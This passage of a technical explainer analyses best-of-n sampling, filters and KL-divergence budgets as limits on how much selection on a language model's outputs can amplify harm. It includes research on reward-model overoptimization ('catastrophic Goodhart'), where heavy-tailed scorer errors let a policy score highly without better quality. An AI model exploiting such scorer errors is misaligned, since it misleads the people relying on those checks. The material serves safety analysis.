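- The average KL divergence over the two prompts is 3.51 nats, and raising e to that power suggests a limit of 33.
- The average number of draws per request suggests a limit of about 500.

These figures are all too low because they give weight to the easy prompt, which produces no harm.

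A developer can avoid the problem by running a quantilizer separately on each prompt. This holds the pass rate at q and lets the score threshold vary, so a 0.1-quantilizer can't make harm more than ten times as likely on any prompt. But most of the answers it returns for the hard prompt would fail the original test, since only one in a thousand of the model's answers to that prompt passes.

Another option is to limit the number of retries. If the program returns a harmless refusal after ten failed draws, any harmful answer must be one of those ten draws, so its probability is at most ten times the base rate on every prompt. In the example, this lowers the overall probability of harm from 0.25 to about 0.0025. The program almost always answers the easy prompt but refuses the hard one about 99% of the time.

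## What does picking the best of n samples cost, and why is the usual formula only an upper bound?

Picking the best of n samples shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, whatever the scorer measures. This is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. The formula is exact only if no output ever comes up twice, though several well-known papers from 2020 on gave it as the exact divergence. Language models can produce the same output more than once, especially on short factual questions, and on such prompts the true divergence can be far smaller.

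### The formula when no output repeats

Suppose a model's output distribution P covers so many possible outputs, each so improbable, that two draws never coincide. Each output has a rank u, the share of P's probability mass on outputs that score no higher. An output with rank 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of draws. The rank of a single draw from P is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

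Best-of-n returns the draw with the highest rank. That rank is at most u only if all n draws have ranks of at most u, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, n·u^(n−1). A single draw from P has density 1 at every rank, so n·u^(n−1) is also the density ratio of an output with rank u. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over winners:

KL(Q||P) = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u].

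Integration by parts gives the remaining average:

E[log u] = ∫ n·u^(n−1) · log u du = 0 − ∫ u^(n−1) du = −1/n,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Therefore

KL(Q||P) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The scorer determines each output's rank but not the distribution of the winner's rank, so the result does not depend on the scorer.

| n | log n | KL divergence (nats) | Share of outputs that become likelier |
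|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 37% |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 0.69% |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 0.018% |

The last column comes from finding the rank at which n·u^(n−1) equals 1. Outputs above that rank gain probability and all others lose it.

For large n the divergence is almost exactly one nat below log n. A filter that passed only the top 1/n of outputs would have a divergence of log n. Best-of-n is less strict because it sometimes selects an output from below the top 1/n. This happens when all n draws miss the top 1/n, which has probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37% for large n. Reaching a divergence of k nats takes about e^(k+1) samples, so each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by 2.7.

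### How the formula came to be used as an equality

The formula appears in a footnote to an appendix of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained language models to write summaries that people prefer. The researchers wanted to know whether best-of-n or reinforcement learning moved the model further for the same gain in reward. They tried best-of-n with n as high as 2,048, where the formula gives 6.6 nats. The footnote presents the formula as a way to calculate the divergence of best-of-n "analytically" and attaches no condition to it.

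OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, calls the usual formula "the exact answer" provided that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has a positive probability. A language model never strictly meets this condition, because every text it can write has a positive probability. The post nevertheless uses a language model as its real-life example: WebGPT, which answers questions by browsing the web.

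Later the same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) again left out the condition in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They cite the summarization paper for the formula and say that they computed the distances for best-of-n "analytically". They studied how the true quality of outputs changes as selection on an imperfect score gets stronger, and they plotted their best-of-n results against the square root of the formula's value. They chose a curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

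The formula was convenient because it made whole curves easy to plot. The same OpenAI post describes how to estimate average quality for many values of n from one set of N outputs. The method sorts the outputs by score and weights each one's quality by the fraction of possible batches of size n in which it has the highest score. The k-th output from the bottom has the highest score in C(k − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible batches, because the other n − 1 members must come from the k − 1 outputs below it. (C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N.) The weighted average is the vertical coordinate for that n, and the formula gives the horizontal coordinate without any sampling.

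Beirami and colleagues list six works that use the expression as an equality, including these three. They first released their correction in January 2024 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They say the 2022 post leaves its assumption implicit. This is a little unfair, because the post names the condition, although it doesn't say how far off the formula might be when the condition fails.

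### A model with only two outputs

Beirami and colleagues refute the equality with a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a scorer that prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, so Q(0) = 2^(−n) and Q(1) = 1 − 2^(−n). As n grows, Q(1) approaches 1, which is twice the model's original probability of 1/2. The density ratio therefore never exceeds 2, and the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The true value is 0.69 nats at both n = 10 and n = 1,000, but the formula gives 1.40 and 5.91.

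The divergence also levels off for any model with a finite list of outputs. Let ε∞ be the probability under P of the highest-scoring output. With enough draws, best-of-n returns that output almost every time, and the divergence approaches log(1/ε∞). It never exceeds this limit, because each additional draw shifts probability toward outputs whose density ratios are already higher, which can only increase the divergence.

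### The exact distribution and the proof of the bound

To find the correct value one needs the exact probability of each output under best-of-n. Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from P scores no higher than y, which is the rank of y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n, and all n score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^n. The winner is y in the first case but not the second, so

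Q(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

Beirami and colleagues prove this for a finite list of outputs with no tied scores. If scores tie, breaking the ties in a fixed order makes the result apply. In the bathroom tiles example with n = 2, the safe detailed reply has F = 0.8 and F⁻ = 0.5, which gives 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39, as before.

To prove that the formula is an upper bound, we put the outputs back on the scale from 0 to 1. Each output y now occupies a block from a = F⁻(y) to b = F(y), with width P(y). Sampling from P is the same as choosing a uniformly random point on the scale and returning the output whose block contains it. Best-of-n chooses n points and returns the output whose block contains the highest one. The highest point has density n·u^(n−1), as it did when no output repeated, and integrating it from a to b gives Q(y) = b^n − a^n.

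The old derivation in effect calculated how far the distribution of the highest point had moved. The user never sees the point, only which block it fell in. For each block, compare the old contribution with the true one:

∫ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du − Q(y) · log(Q(y)/P(y)),

where the integral runs from a to b. Both terms can go under one integral, since the density integrates to Q(y) over the block. The difference then equals Q(y) times another KL divergence, that of the highest point's distribution within the block from a uniform distribution on the same block. A KL divergence is never negative, so the true contribution is at most the old one. Adding up over all blocks turns the old contributions into a single integral from 0 to 1, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. The true divergence is therefore at most that value.

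Here is the calculation for the bathroom example with n = 2.

| Reply | Block | Contribution to the formula | True contribution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 to 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.173 | 0.048 |
| Detailed, safe | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.003 |
| Detailed, dangerous | 0.8 to 1 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.001 |
| Total | | 0.193 | 0.141 | 0.052 |

Most of the gap comes from the vague reply. Within its block the density rises from 0 to 1, so the highest point is much more likely to fall near the top of the block than near the bottom. The formula counts this shift as a change, but the user gets the vague reply wherever in the block the point falls.

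The proof doesn't depend on the prompt, so the bound also holds for the average divergence over any mix of prompts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the bound from the principle that processing data (here, replacing a point with its block) can't increase a divergence, and extends the method to other measures of change.

### How far off can the formula be?

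The total gap is the sum of the gaps for the individual blocks, and Beirami and colleagues bound it from both sides. Their upper bound is

gap ≤ 2n(n − 1) · Σ P(y)².

The sum Σ P(y)² is the probability that two independent draws from P give the same output. A set of n draws has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the bound on the gap is four times the expected number of identical pairs. If two draws match with probability one in a million and n is 16, the formula is off by less than 0.0005 nats. If no output has a probability above δ, the sum is at most δ, and the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ.

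When n is large, this bound makes the formula look less reliable than it is. With 10,000 equally likely outputs and n = 100, the bound allows a gap of 1.98 nats, more than half of the formula's 3.62, but the true gap is only about 0.000004 nats. In Beirami and colleagues' plots for uniform distributions, the formula stays close to the true KL divergence until n approaches the number of outputs.

One can get a better condition from a step inside their proof. It limits the KL divergence within a block to (n − 1) · P(y)/b, where b is the upper end of the block. They derive this for blocks where a is at least half of b, but it holds for the others too. Weighting by Q(y) and adding up gives a gap of at most (n − 1) · δ times the average of 1/b. The winning point u is never above b, so the average of 1/b is at most the average of 1/u, which is n/(n − 1). The result is

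gap ≤ n · δ.

For 10,000 equally likely outputs and n = 100, this is 0.01 nats. The formula is therefore accurate whenever n is small compared with 1/δ, even if n² is not. If a model's most likely reply to a prompt has a probability of one in 100,000, the formula is off by at most 0.00064 nats at n = 64.

The lower bound concerns the opposite case, in which n is so large that best-of-n nearly always finds the highest-scoring output. Beirami and colleagues keep only the gap for that output's block, since the other gaps can't be negative. Once n is far above 1/ε∞, what remains is

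gap ≥ log(n · ε∞) − 1, approximately.

The corollary gives the gap as log(n · ε∞) plus an error term that is small relative to log n. The error term includes the missing nat, which matters in practice. In the two-output example at n = 1,000, log(n · ε∞) is 6.21 nats, which is more than the formula's value, so the gap cannot be that large. Subtracting one nat gives 5.21, close to the true gap of 5.22.

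Between these two cases, the size of the gap depends on where the likely outputs rank. Suppose a model gives one standard refusal half of the time and otherwise writes replies that never repeat. With n = 64 and a scorer that ranks the refusal lowest, best-of-64 practically never returns it, and the formula's 3.17 nats is almost exactly right, even though the upper bounds on the gap are useless for this model. If the scorer ranks the refusal highest, best-of-64 returns it practically every time and the divergence is only 0.69 nats. A filter's divergence depends only on p, but the divergence of best-of-n can vary widely with the scorer, even for the same model and n, while the formula's upper bound stays the same.

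The divergence can also level off and then rise again. In one example that Beirami and colleagues plot, the model has five outputs. The highest-scoring one has a probability of one in ten thousand, and the other four share the rest equally. The exact values are as follows.

| n | Formula (nats) | True KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.82 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.67 |
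| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 9.21 |

At n = 100, best-of-n nearly always returns the second-best output. Its probability in a single sample is about one quarter, so the divergence is roughly log 4, or 1.39 nats, plus a small contribution from the few batches that contain the best output. The divergence rises steeply only when n gets near 10,000 and the best output starts to appear regularly, and it levels off at log 10,000.

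### Estimating the true divergence

Computing the divergence exactly requires F(y) and F⁻(y), which for text are as impractical to compute as a filter's acceptance probability. But a developer does know the probability of the output that best-of-n returned, and Beirami and colleagues build their estimators from it.

Their first estimator uses the fact that best-of-n can return y only if y is among the n draws. This has probability 1 − (1 − P(y))^n, so Q(y) is at most that. Writing ε for P(y), the estimate is

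log( (1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε ),

and its average over winners is an upper bound on the divergence. It levels off correctly when n is large. But when repeats are rare it is close to log n, which is (n − 1)/n too high.

The second estimator corrects this. It starts from a proven bound that treats the highest-scoring output as one block of width ε∞ and everything below it as if no output repeated. With ε in place of ε∞, the bound is

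d(ε) = (1 − ε)^n · [log n + (n − 1) · log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)^n) · log( (1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε ).

The first term covers winners below the top block, and the second covers the top block. A developer usually doesn't know ε∞, so the estimator uses the winning output's probability instead. The estimate always lies between 0 and log n − (n − 1)/n, so its average is at least as accurate as the formula, as long as that average stays above the true divergence.

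Beirami and colleagues conjecture that it always does. They offer no proof, but report that tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests agreed with the conjecture. This is a weaker guarantee than the formula has, since the formula is a proven upper bound.

In the bathroom example with n = 10, best-of-n returns the dangerous reply 89% of the time, and the estimate is then 1.27 nats. The estimate is 1.09 nats for the safe detailed reply and 0.69 for the very rare vague one. The estimate averages 1.25 nats, while the true divergence is 1.22. The formula gives 1.40, and the first estimator averages 1.46.

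A developer still has to average over many runs of n draws each. The standard deviation of one estimate is at most log n, so the error after averaging M runs is at most log n/√M, and (log n/t)² runs are enough to reach a target error t. Beirami and colleagues claim that a number of runs proportional to log n · log(1/t) is enough, but this doesn't follow from their bound on the standard deviation. They warn that the variance can be high when a rare output would change the estimate a lot. In the five-output example at n = 1,000, nine runs in ten miss the best output, and an estimate from those runs alone is misleadingly low.

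### Tests on Gemma

Beirami and colleagues tested the estimator on Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, using four prompts hand-picked from a public set of instructions. The prompts asked for the capital of France, the function of a computer motherboard, three tips for staying healthy, and a yes/no question made from the sentence "It is going to rain tomorrow." They first scored each response by the probability the model itself assigned to it, then in a second round by its brevity.

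For two of the prompts, including the one about France, the model's answers varied little and the top-scoring answer had a high probability. For these prompts, the formula was clearly too high even at n of about 20, while the estimator came close to the bound d(ε∞). If the top-scoring answer has a probability of 0.9, the divergence can't exceed log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, no matter how many samples one draws, but the formula gives 2.05 nats for n = 20. Scoring by brevity produced similar results.

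These tests show that the formula can fail on ordinary prompts, but they are weaker evidence that the estimator is accurate. The researchers compare the estimator with another upper bound, using a value of ε∞ estimated from 100 samples, rather than with the true divergence. Their choice of scores also favors large gaps. Ranking responses by probability puts the most likely response first, which makes ε∞ as large as possible, and the shortest response to a question with a one-word answer is often very likely too. If a reward model ranked a fuller, rarer answer about Paris highest, ε∞ would be smaller and the formula would stay accurate up to a larger n.

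They also had the model translate text into German and French. One prompt used the sentence "I want to buy bread," which has few natural translations, and another used their own paper's abstract, which has many. As n grows, the formula should start to overestimate the divergence much sooner for the sentence than for the abstract.

### What the correction changes

Published plots of reward against KL divergence understate the reward that best-of-n achieves at a given divergence. Researchers measured the reward at each n directly but calculated the divergence with the formula, which placed points too far to the right wherever outputs repeated. Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published curves conservative, because the true curve reaches the same reward with the same divergence or less.

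How far the true divergence falls below the formula depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset call for long replies, with no two samples the same, and on the other half the top-scoring answer has probability 0.95. At n = 64, the divergence is 3.17 nats on the first half and 0.05 on the second. The average is 1.61 nats, about half the 3.17 that a plot based on the formula would show.

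Earlier comparisons with reinforcement learning still hold after the correction. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that, at the same average reward, the model trained by reinforcement learning was further from its starting point than best-of-n was. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence. If anything, both papers overestimated the divergence of best-of-n, so the true difference is at least as large as they reported.

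Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for best-of-n that gives true quality as d · (α − β · d), where α and β are constants and d is the square root of the formula's value. Since the formula depends only on n, the curve describes how quality changes with the number of samples, and its successful prediction up to n = 60,000 still holds. But it may not describe how quality changes with KL divergence. The formula is guaranteed to be within 0.1 nats of the true KL divergence at n = 60,000 only if the most likely reply to a prompt has a probability below about one in 600,000.

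When the scorer is imperfect, true quality rises with n at first and then falls. The correction shifts this whole curve to the left, including its peak, so quality starts to decline at a smaller divergence than the published plots indicate. Past the peak, the corrected curve can lie below the published one. The claim that the real tradeoff is never worse than the reported one therefore holds only while reward rises with n. The score that best-of-n selects on always rises with n, but the quality it is supposed to measure does not always do so.

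If a developer used the formula to choose an n for which log n − (n − 1)/n fits a KL budget, that choice remains valid because the true divergence also fits the budget on every prompt. Inferring n from a measured divergence is less reliable. In the two-output example, the measured divergence would be 0.69 nats at both n = 10 and n = 10,000, and the bound implies only that n was at least 5.

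## How much can best-of-n amplify harm, and can the KL figure tell us?

Best-of-n can make a harmful output at most n times as likely, whatever the scorer measures. The winner can be harmful only if at least one of the n draws was harmful. If harm has base rate ε, all n draws are harmless with probability (1 − ε)^n, so

Q(H) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≤ nε.

The simpler limit, nε, is the average number of harmful draws, as in the counting argument for filters. With ε = 0.001 and n = 64, the simpler limit is 0.064 and the tighter one is 0.062. The gap widens as nε approaches 1. At n = 1,000, the tighter limit is 0.63, while the simpler one is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

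Best-of-n makes n draws on every prompt, so the factor n limits the overall rate of harm as well as the rate on each prompt. A retrying filter's factor, 1/p, varies from prompt to prompt.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n returns any given output y at most n times as often as a single draw from P does. The proof compares best-of-n with a procedure that draws n outputs and returns one of them at random, which produces the same distribution as a single draw from P. When a batch contains y, the random procedure returns y with probability at least 1/n, and best-of-n returns it with probability at most 1.

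Since no density ratio exceeds n, best-of-n can raise the average of any nonnegative quantity at most n-fold. Huang and colleagues apply this to the scorer's own errors. Let e² be the average squared difference between score and true quality under P. Among the winners, the average squared error is at most n·e², so the average absolute error is at most √n·e. If scores run from 0 to 1 and e is 0.05, the winner's score at n = 64 could be wrong by as much as 0.4 on average. Huang and colleagues also show that growth with n can occur, by constructing cases in which best-of-n falls short of a good alternative policy by √n·e, up to logarithmic factors.

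### The effect of rank

How close best-of-n comes to the limit depends on where the harmful outputs rank. If they fill the ranks from a to b, the probability of selecting one is b^n − a^n, the same formula as for a single output. If they fill several separate bands of ranks, the total probability is the sum over the bands.

The density ratio at rank u is n·u^(n−1), which increases with u. So for a given base rate ε, best-of-n amplifies an event most when the event fills the top ranks, from 1 − ε to 1. Its probability under best-of-n is then 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is the limit above. The dangerous reply in the bathroom example was such a case because it ranked first.

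Here are some other positions for an event with base rate 0.001, at n = 64.

| Ranks of the harmful outputs | Probability after best-of-64 | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 to 1 | 0.062 | 62 |
| 0.989 to 0.990 | 0.033 | 33 |
| 0.949 to 0.950 | 0.0024 | 2.4 |
| 0.899 to 0.900 | 0.00008 | 0.08 |
| 0.4995 to 0.5005 | 7 × 10^−21 | 7 × 10^−18 |

Best-of-64 makes a harmful output more likely only if it ranks in about the top 6%, and it almost never selects one ranked at the median. If harmful outputs are spread evenly across all the ranks, their total probability doesn't change.

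A test at one value of n can fail to predict how likely harm is at another. Compared with sampling from P, harmful outputs in a thin band at rank 0.99 are about 9 times as likely at n = 10 and 37 times as likely at n = 100. At n = 1,000 they are only about 1/23 as likely, because nearly every batch contains something that outscores them. Harmful outputs at the very top of the ranking keep becoming more likely as n grows.

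### Exponentiating the KL divergence

For a filter, raising e to the power of the KL divergence gives 1/p, the true limit on amplification. The same calculation for best-of-n gives

e^(log n − (n − 1)/n) = (n/e) · e^(1/n),

which approaches n/e, or about 0.37n, as n grows. At n = 64 it gives 24, while the true limit is 64. A developer who relied on the lower figure would conclude that harm with a base rate of 0.001 can't exceed 0.024, but it can reach 0.062.

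The calculation fails for best-of-n because the density ratio varies between winners, whereas a filter gives every accepted output the same ratio. When no output repeats, the winner's log ratio is log n + (n − 1) · log u. This reaches log n at the top rank, but its average is almost one nat lower.

For every n above 1, about 63% of winners have a density ratio above e^KL. The KL is the average of the winner's log ratio. If u is the winner's rank, scaled from 0 to 1, the log ratio exceeds this average when log u > −1/n, or equivalently when u^n > 1/e. The winner's rank is at most x with probability x^n, so u^n is uniform between 0 and 1 and exceeds 1/e with probability 1 − 1/e.

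The Rényi divergences show how the figure climbs from n/e to n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* gives an upper bound for best-of-n at every order α:

D_α(Q||P) ≤ 1/(α − 1) · log( n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1) ).

At n = 64, exponentiating this bound gives 32 at order 2 and 50 at order 10. The figure approaches 64 as the order α grows, because higher orders give more weight to the largest density ratios.

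For any method of selection, e^KL is at most the largest density ratio, because an average can't exceed a maximum. The exact KL divergence therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst amplification, not an upper bound. The published formula for best-of-n can overstate the divergence, so it doesn't reliably give even a lower bound. In the model with two equally likely outputs, exponentiating the formula's value at n = 1,000 gives a factor of 368, but no output can become more than twice as likely.

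If a paper reports only the formula's value, readers can still recover n from it. A value of 5.91 nats means n was 1,000, so harm could have become up to 1,000 times as likely.

### What a KL budget alone allows

Other methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, control the KL divergence without fixing a number of draws. Suppose a developer knows only that a distribution Q has a KL divergence from P of at most d nats.

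To find the worst case, sort the outputs into two groups, harmful and harmless. Merging outputs into groups can't increase a KL divergence, by the same data-processing principle that makes the best-of-n formula an upper bound. Writing h for Q(H), this gives

h · log(h/ε) + (1 − h) · log((1 − h)/(1 − ε)) ≤ d.

The largest h that satisfies this inequality is the true worst case. You can reach it by multiplying the probability of every harmful output by one constant and that of every harmless output by another.

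A filter that passes one output in a hundred has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.61 nats. With that budget and a base rate of harm of 0.0001, the inequality allows the probability of harm, h, to reach 0.574. Most outputs could then be harmful, and harm could be more than 5,700 times as likely as before. If no density ratio could exceed 100, the probability of harm would be at most 0.01.

| Base rate of harm | Most harm with KL ≤ log 100 | Most harm with density ratios ≤ 100 |
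|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 57% | 1% |
| 0.000001 | 38% | 0.01% |
| 0.000000001 | 25% | 0.00001% |

The columns differ so much because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so the whole KL budget can go toward making a single rare event more likely. In the second row, harmful outputs become about 5,740 times as likely, but the logarithm of 5,740 is only 8.66. Harmful outputs make up 57% of draws, so they contribute 4.97 nats. The harmless outputs become rarer and contribute −0.36 nats, which brings the total to 4.61.

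When harm is rare, a good approximation to the KL limit is

h ≤ (d + log 2)/log(1/ε).

This bound follows from dropping the small positive term that contains log(1/(1 − ε)) and using the fact that −h · log h − (1 − h) · log(1 − h) is at most log 2. The bound depends on the base rate only through its logarithm, so making harm a hundred times rarer in the original model gives little extra protection. Under a cap on the density ratio, the same change reduces the worst case a hundredfold.

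Training with a KL penalty can produce large density ratios even when the total divergence is small. If β is the weight of the penalty, such training ideally makes Q(y) proportional to P(y) · e^(score/β). Huang and colleagues point out that the density ratio of this distribution is exponential in general. Suppose one output in a million scores 1, all others score 0, and β is 0.1. The high-scoring outputs become about 21,600 times as likely, rising from one in a million to about one in 46, but the KL divergence is only 0.19 nats. A small KL divergence therefore does not rule out a large increase in harm if the outputs that fool the scorer are also harmful.

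A KL limit does bound how much any event's probability can change in absolute terms. By Pinsker's inequality, the change is at most √(d/2). A budget of 0.02 nats, for example, can raise the probability of harm by at most 0.1. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026), which concerns agents trained for environments that may differ from the expected one, turns this into a limit on the density ratio:

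Q(y)/P(y) ≤ 1 + √(d/2)/P(y).

The limit on amplification gets weaker as the outcome gets rarer. It is useful in that setting for transitions whose original probability is above a known minimum. For harm with a base rate of one in a million, a KL budget of 0.02 nats limits amplification to a factor of about 100,000.

### When a KL limit does protect

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) shows when a KL limit can protect in much the same way as a cap on the density ratio. It compares a generative model with a "safe" one trained without a particular copyrighted work. The safe model would reproduce the work only by accident, so if the two models are close enough, the first should rarely reproduce it either. A cap on the density ratio guarantees this directly. A KL limit gives a similar guarantee only if the log density ratio rarely strays far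 from its average, and the guarantee then includes an extra term for the chance that it does.

The same reasoning applies to harm. Choose any threshold t and divide the harmful outputs into those with a density ratio of at most e^t and those with a higher one. The first group has a probability of at most e^t · ε under Q. The second group can't be more likely than the event that a draw from Q has a ratio above e^t. Therefore

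Q(H) ≤ e^t · ε + (probability under Q of a density ratio above e^t).

For a filter, setting t to the KL divergence makes the second term zero and gives the limit ε/p. For best-of-n with no repeats, the same choice makes the second term 0.63, so the bound is useless for rare harms. Raising t to log n removes the term and gives a bound of nε. In the example with 57% harm, the second term is 0.574 for every t below 8.66, so the bound never falls below 57%.

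Using a KL limit for safety therefore also requires knowing how the log ratio varies across the outputs of Q, which an average KL figure doesn't show. A sample of outputs can also miss this variation if the harmful outputs are rare under Q but have very large ratios.

### Rare outputs with extreme costs

So far harm has been an event that either happens or doesn't. A KL budget protects even less when harm varies in degree and some outputs are extremely harmful. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a reward model whose score equals an output's true quality plus an error. They prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target score, some policy has a higher average score and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as one likes. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than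 any decaying exponential function of x. If the heavy tail comes from the error, such a policy can have an enormous average score while its true quality is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

The proof moves a small amount of probability to very high values. Let X be the heavy-tailed quantity and choose a large threshold t. Raise the total probability of values above t to c/t, where c is a constant, and reduce all other probabilities proportionally to make room. The values above t then contribute at least t · c/t = c to the average. The KL divergence is at most

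(c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)).

For a heavy-tailed quantity, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t increases. The contribution to the average stays at c or more, and since c can be any number, we can make the average as large as we like.

The theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including the cost of an output. Suppose costs start at $1 and exceed x dollars with probability x^−3, so the average is $1.50. The table gives three ways of shifting probability to the most expensive outputs.

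| Costs made likelier | Probability before | Probability after | KL (nats) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $1,000 | 10^−9 | 10^−2 | 0.15 | $16.50 |
| Above $1 million | 10^−18 | 10^−5 | 0.0003 | $16.50 |
| Above $1 billion | 10^−27 | 10^−6 | 0.00005 | $1,500 |

In the last row, the average harm is a thousand times higher, but the KL divergence is close to zero. The density ratio of the harmful outputs is 10^21.

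A cap of r on the density ratio prevents all three. As long as no cost is negative and the average cost under P is finite, the average can grow by at most a factor of r, however large the individual costs are. In this example, best-of-64 can't raise the average above 64 × $1.50 = $96. Even if the scorer always picked the most expensive of the 64 outputs, the average would rise only to about $5.40.

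The cap limits harm but doesn't guarantee any benefit. Kwa and colleagues also consider a filter that passes only outputs scoring above a threshold. They assume that the error in the score is independent of true quality and has a much heavier tail, along with some technical conditions. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the outputs that pass then falls back to the unfiltered average, because the highest scores come almost entirely from large errors. The filter's limit of 1/p keeps growing, so a very strict filter could permit much more harm than the original model without improving the outputs.

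Kwa and colleagues prove that when tails are light, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded average, and the change in the average goes to zero as the divergence does. For quantities whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* shows that the average can rise by at most σ · √(2 · KL). A KL divergence of 0.0003 nats can therefore raise the average by at most about 0.024σ.

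Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also used an optimization method to search for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. A policy that returned the best of these sequences 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The reference language model gave that sequence a probability of about e^−1340, so best-of-n would need roughly e^1335 draws to return it 1% of the time.

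These tests make the extreme case less likely for the two models, but they are limited evidence about harm. The researchers could not search all possible texts, and they measured scores rather than the consequences of acting on an output. Scores can have light tails even when the losses they don't measure have heavy tails, and the researchers mention financial returns as an example of a heavy-tailed quantity.

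Selection can also fail when errors are light-tailed if their size depends on the quality of the output. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality follows a normal distribution. The scorer makes no errors on very good or very bad outputs, but its errors on middling ones are large, normally distributed and zero on average. The highest scores then go mostly to middling outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to where it started. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality decline under strong selection, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed.

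## Do the bounds survive other ways of choosing among n samples?

The limits for best-of-n hold for every procedure that draws n independent outputs from P and returns one of them unchanged. No such procedure can make a harmful output more than n times as likely, or produce a distribution whose KL divergence from P exceeds log n − (n − 1)/n nats. The choice can come from a scorer, a judge model, a vote or a knockout tournament, and it can be partly random. Soft best-of-n, which favors the top-scoring output less strongly, has even lower limits.

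### Judges, votes and tournaments

A judge model that compares drafts in pairs may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking matches these preferences, so the proof for best-of-n doesn't cover such a judge. The following argument covers it, and is given in full because it doesn't come from a published paper.

The earlier limit on harm needs only one fact about best-of-n, that the output it returns is one of the n draws. It therefore applies to any such procedure:

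Q(H) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(H))^n ≤ n · P(H).

This holds for every H, including a single output, so no density ratio exceeds n.

For the KL divergence, suppose that P has a finite list of possible outputs. Sort them by density ratio under Q, highest first, and let B be the distribution that best-of-n would have with a scorer that ranks outputs in this order. Let T be the first k outputs on the list, for any k. Best-of-n with this scorer returns a member of T whenever it draws one, so B(T) = 1 − (1 − P(T))^n, and by the inequality above Q(T) can't be larger. Wherever one cuts the list, B has at least as much probability above the cut as Q does. Since log(Q/P) falls from the top of the list to the bottom, its average is at least as high under B as under Q:

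KL(Q||P) = Σ Q · log(Q/P) ≤ Σ B · log(Q/P) = KL(B||P) − KL(B||Q).

KL(B||Q) is never negative, so KL(Q||P) is at most KL(B||P), which is at most log n − (n − 1)/n by Beirami and colleagues' theorem. The logarithms are all finite because the procedure must return y when all n samples are y, so Q(y) is at least P(y)^n.

In the bathroom example, suppose a judge prefers the dangerous reply to the safe detailed one, the safe one to the vague one, and the vague one to the dangerous one. The program draws two replies and returns the one the judge prefers.

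| Reply | P | Q | Q/P | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, safe | 0.30 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 0.51 |
| Vague | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Detailed, dangerous | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| KL from P (nats) | | 0.019 | | 0.159 |

The judge's preferences nearly cancel out, so the divergence is far below the limit of 0.193 nats for n = 2.

The result also follows from a geometric argument. The limit 1 − (1 − P(H))^n rises more and more slowly as P(H) grows. With limits of this shape, each corner of the region of permitted distributions comes from taking the outputs in some order and giving each as much probability as the limits allow. Best-of-n produces the same distribution when it ranks outputs in that order. Every permitted distribution is a mixture of these corners, so any judge, vote or tournament has the same output distribution as a program that picks a ranking at random and then runs best-of-n.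 KL divergence is convex, so a mixture's divergence is at most the weighted average of its components' divergences, and no mixture can exceed the KL bound for best-of-n.

### Which procedures the argument leaves out

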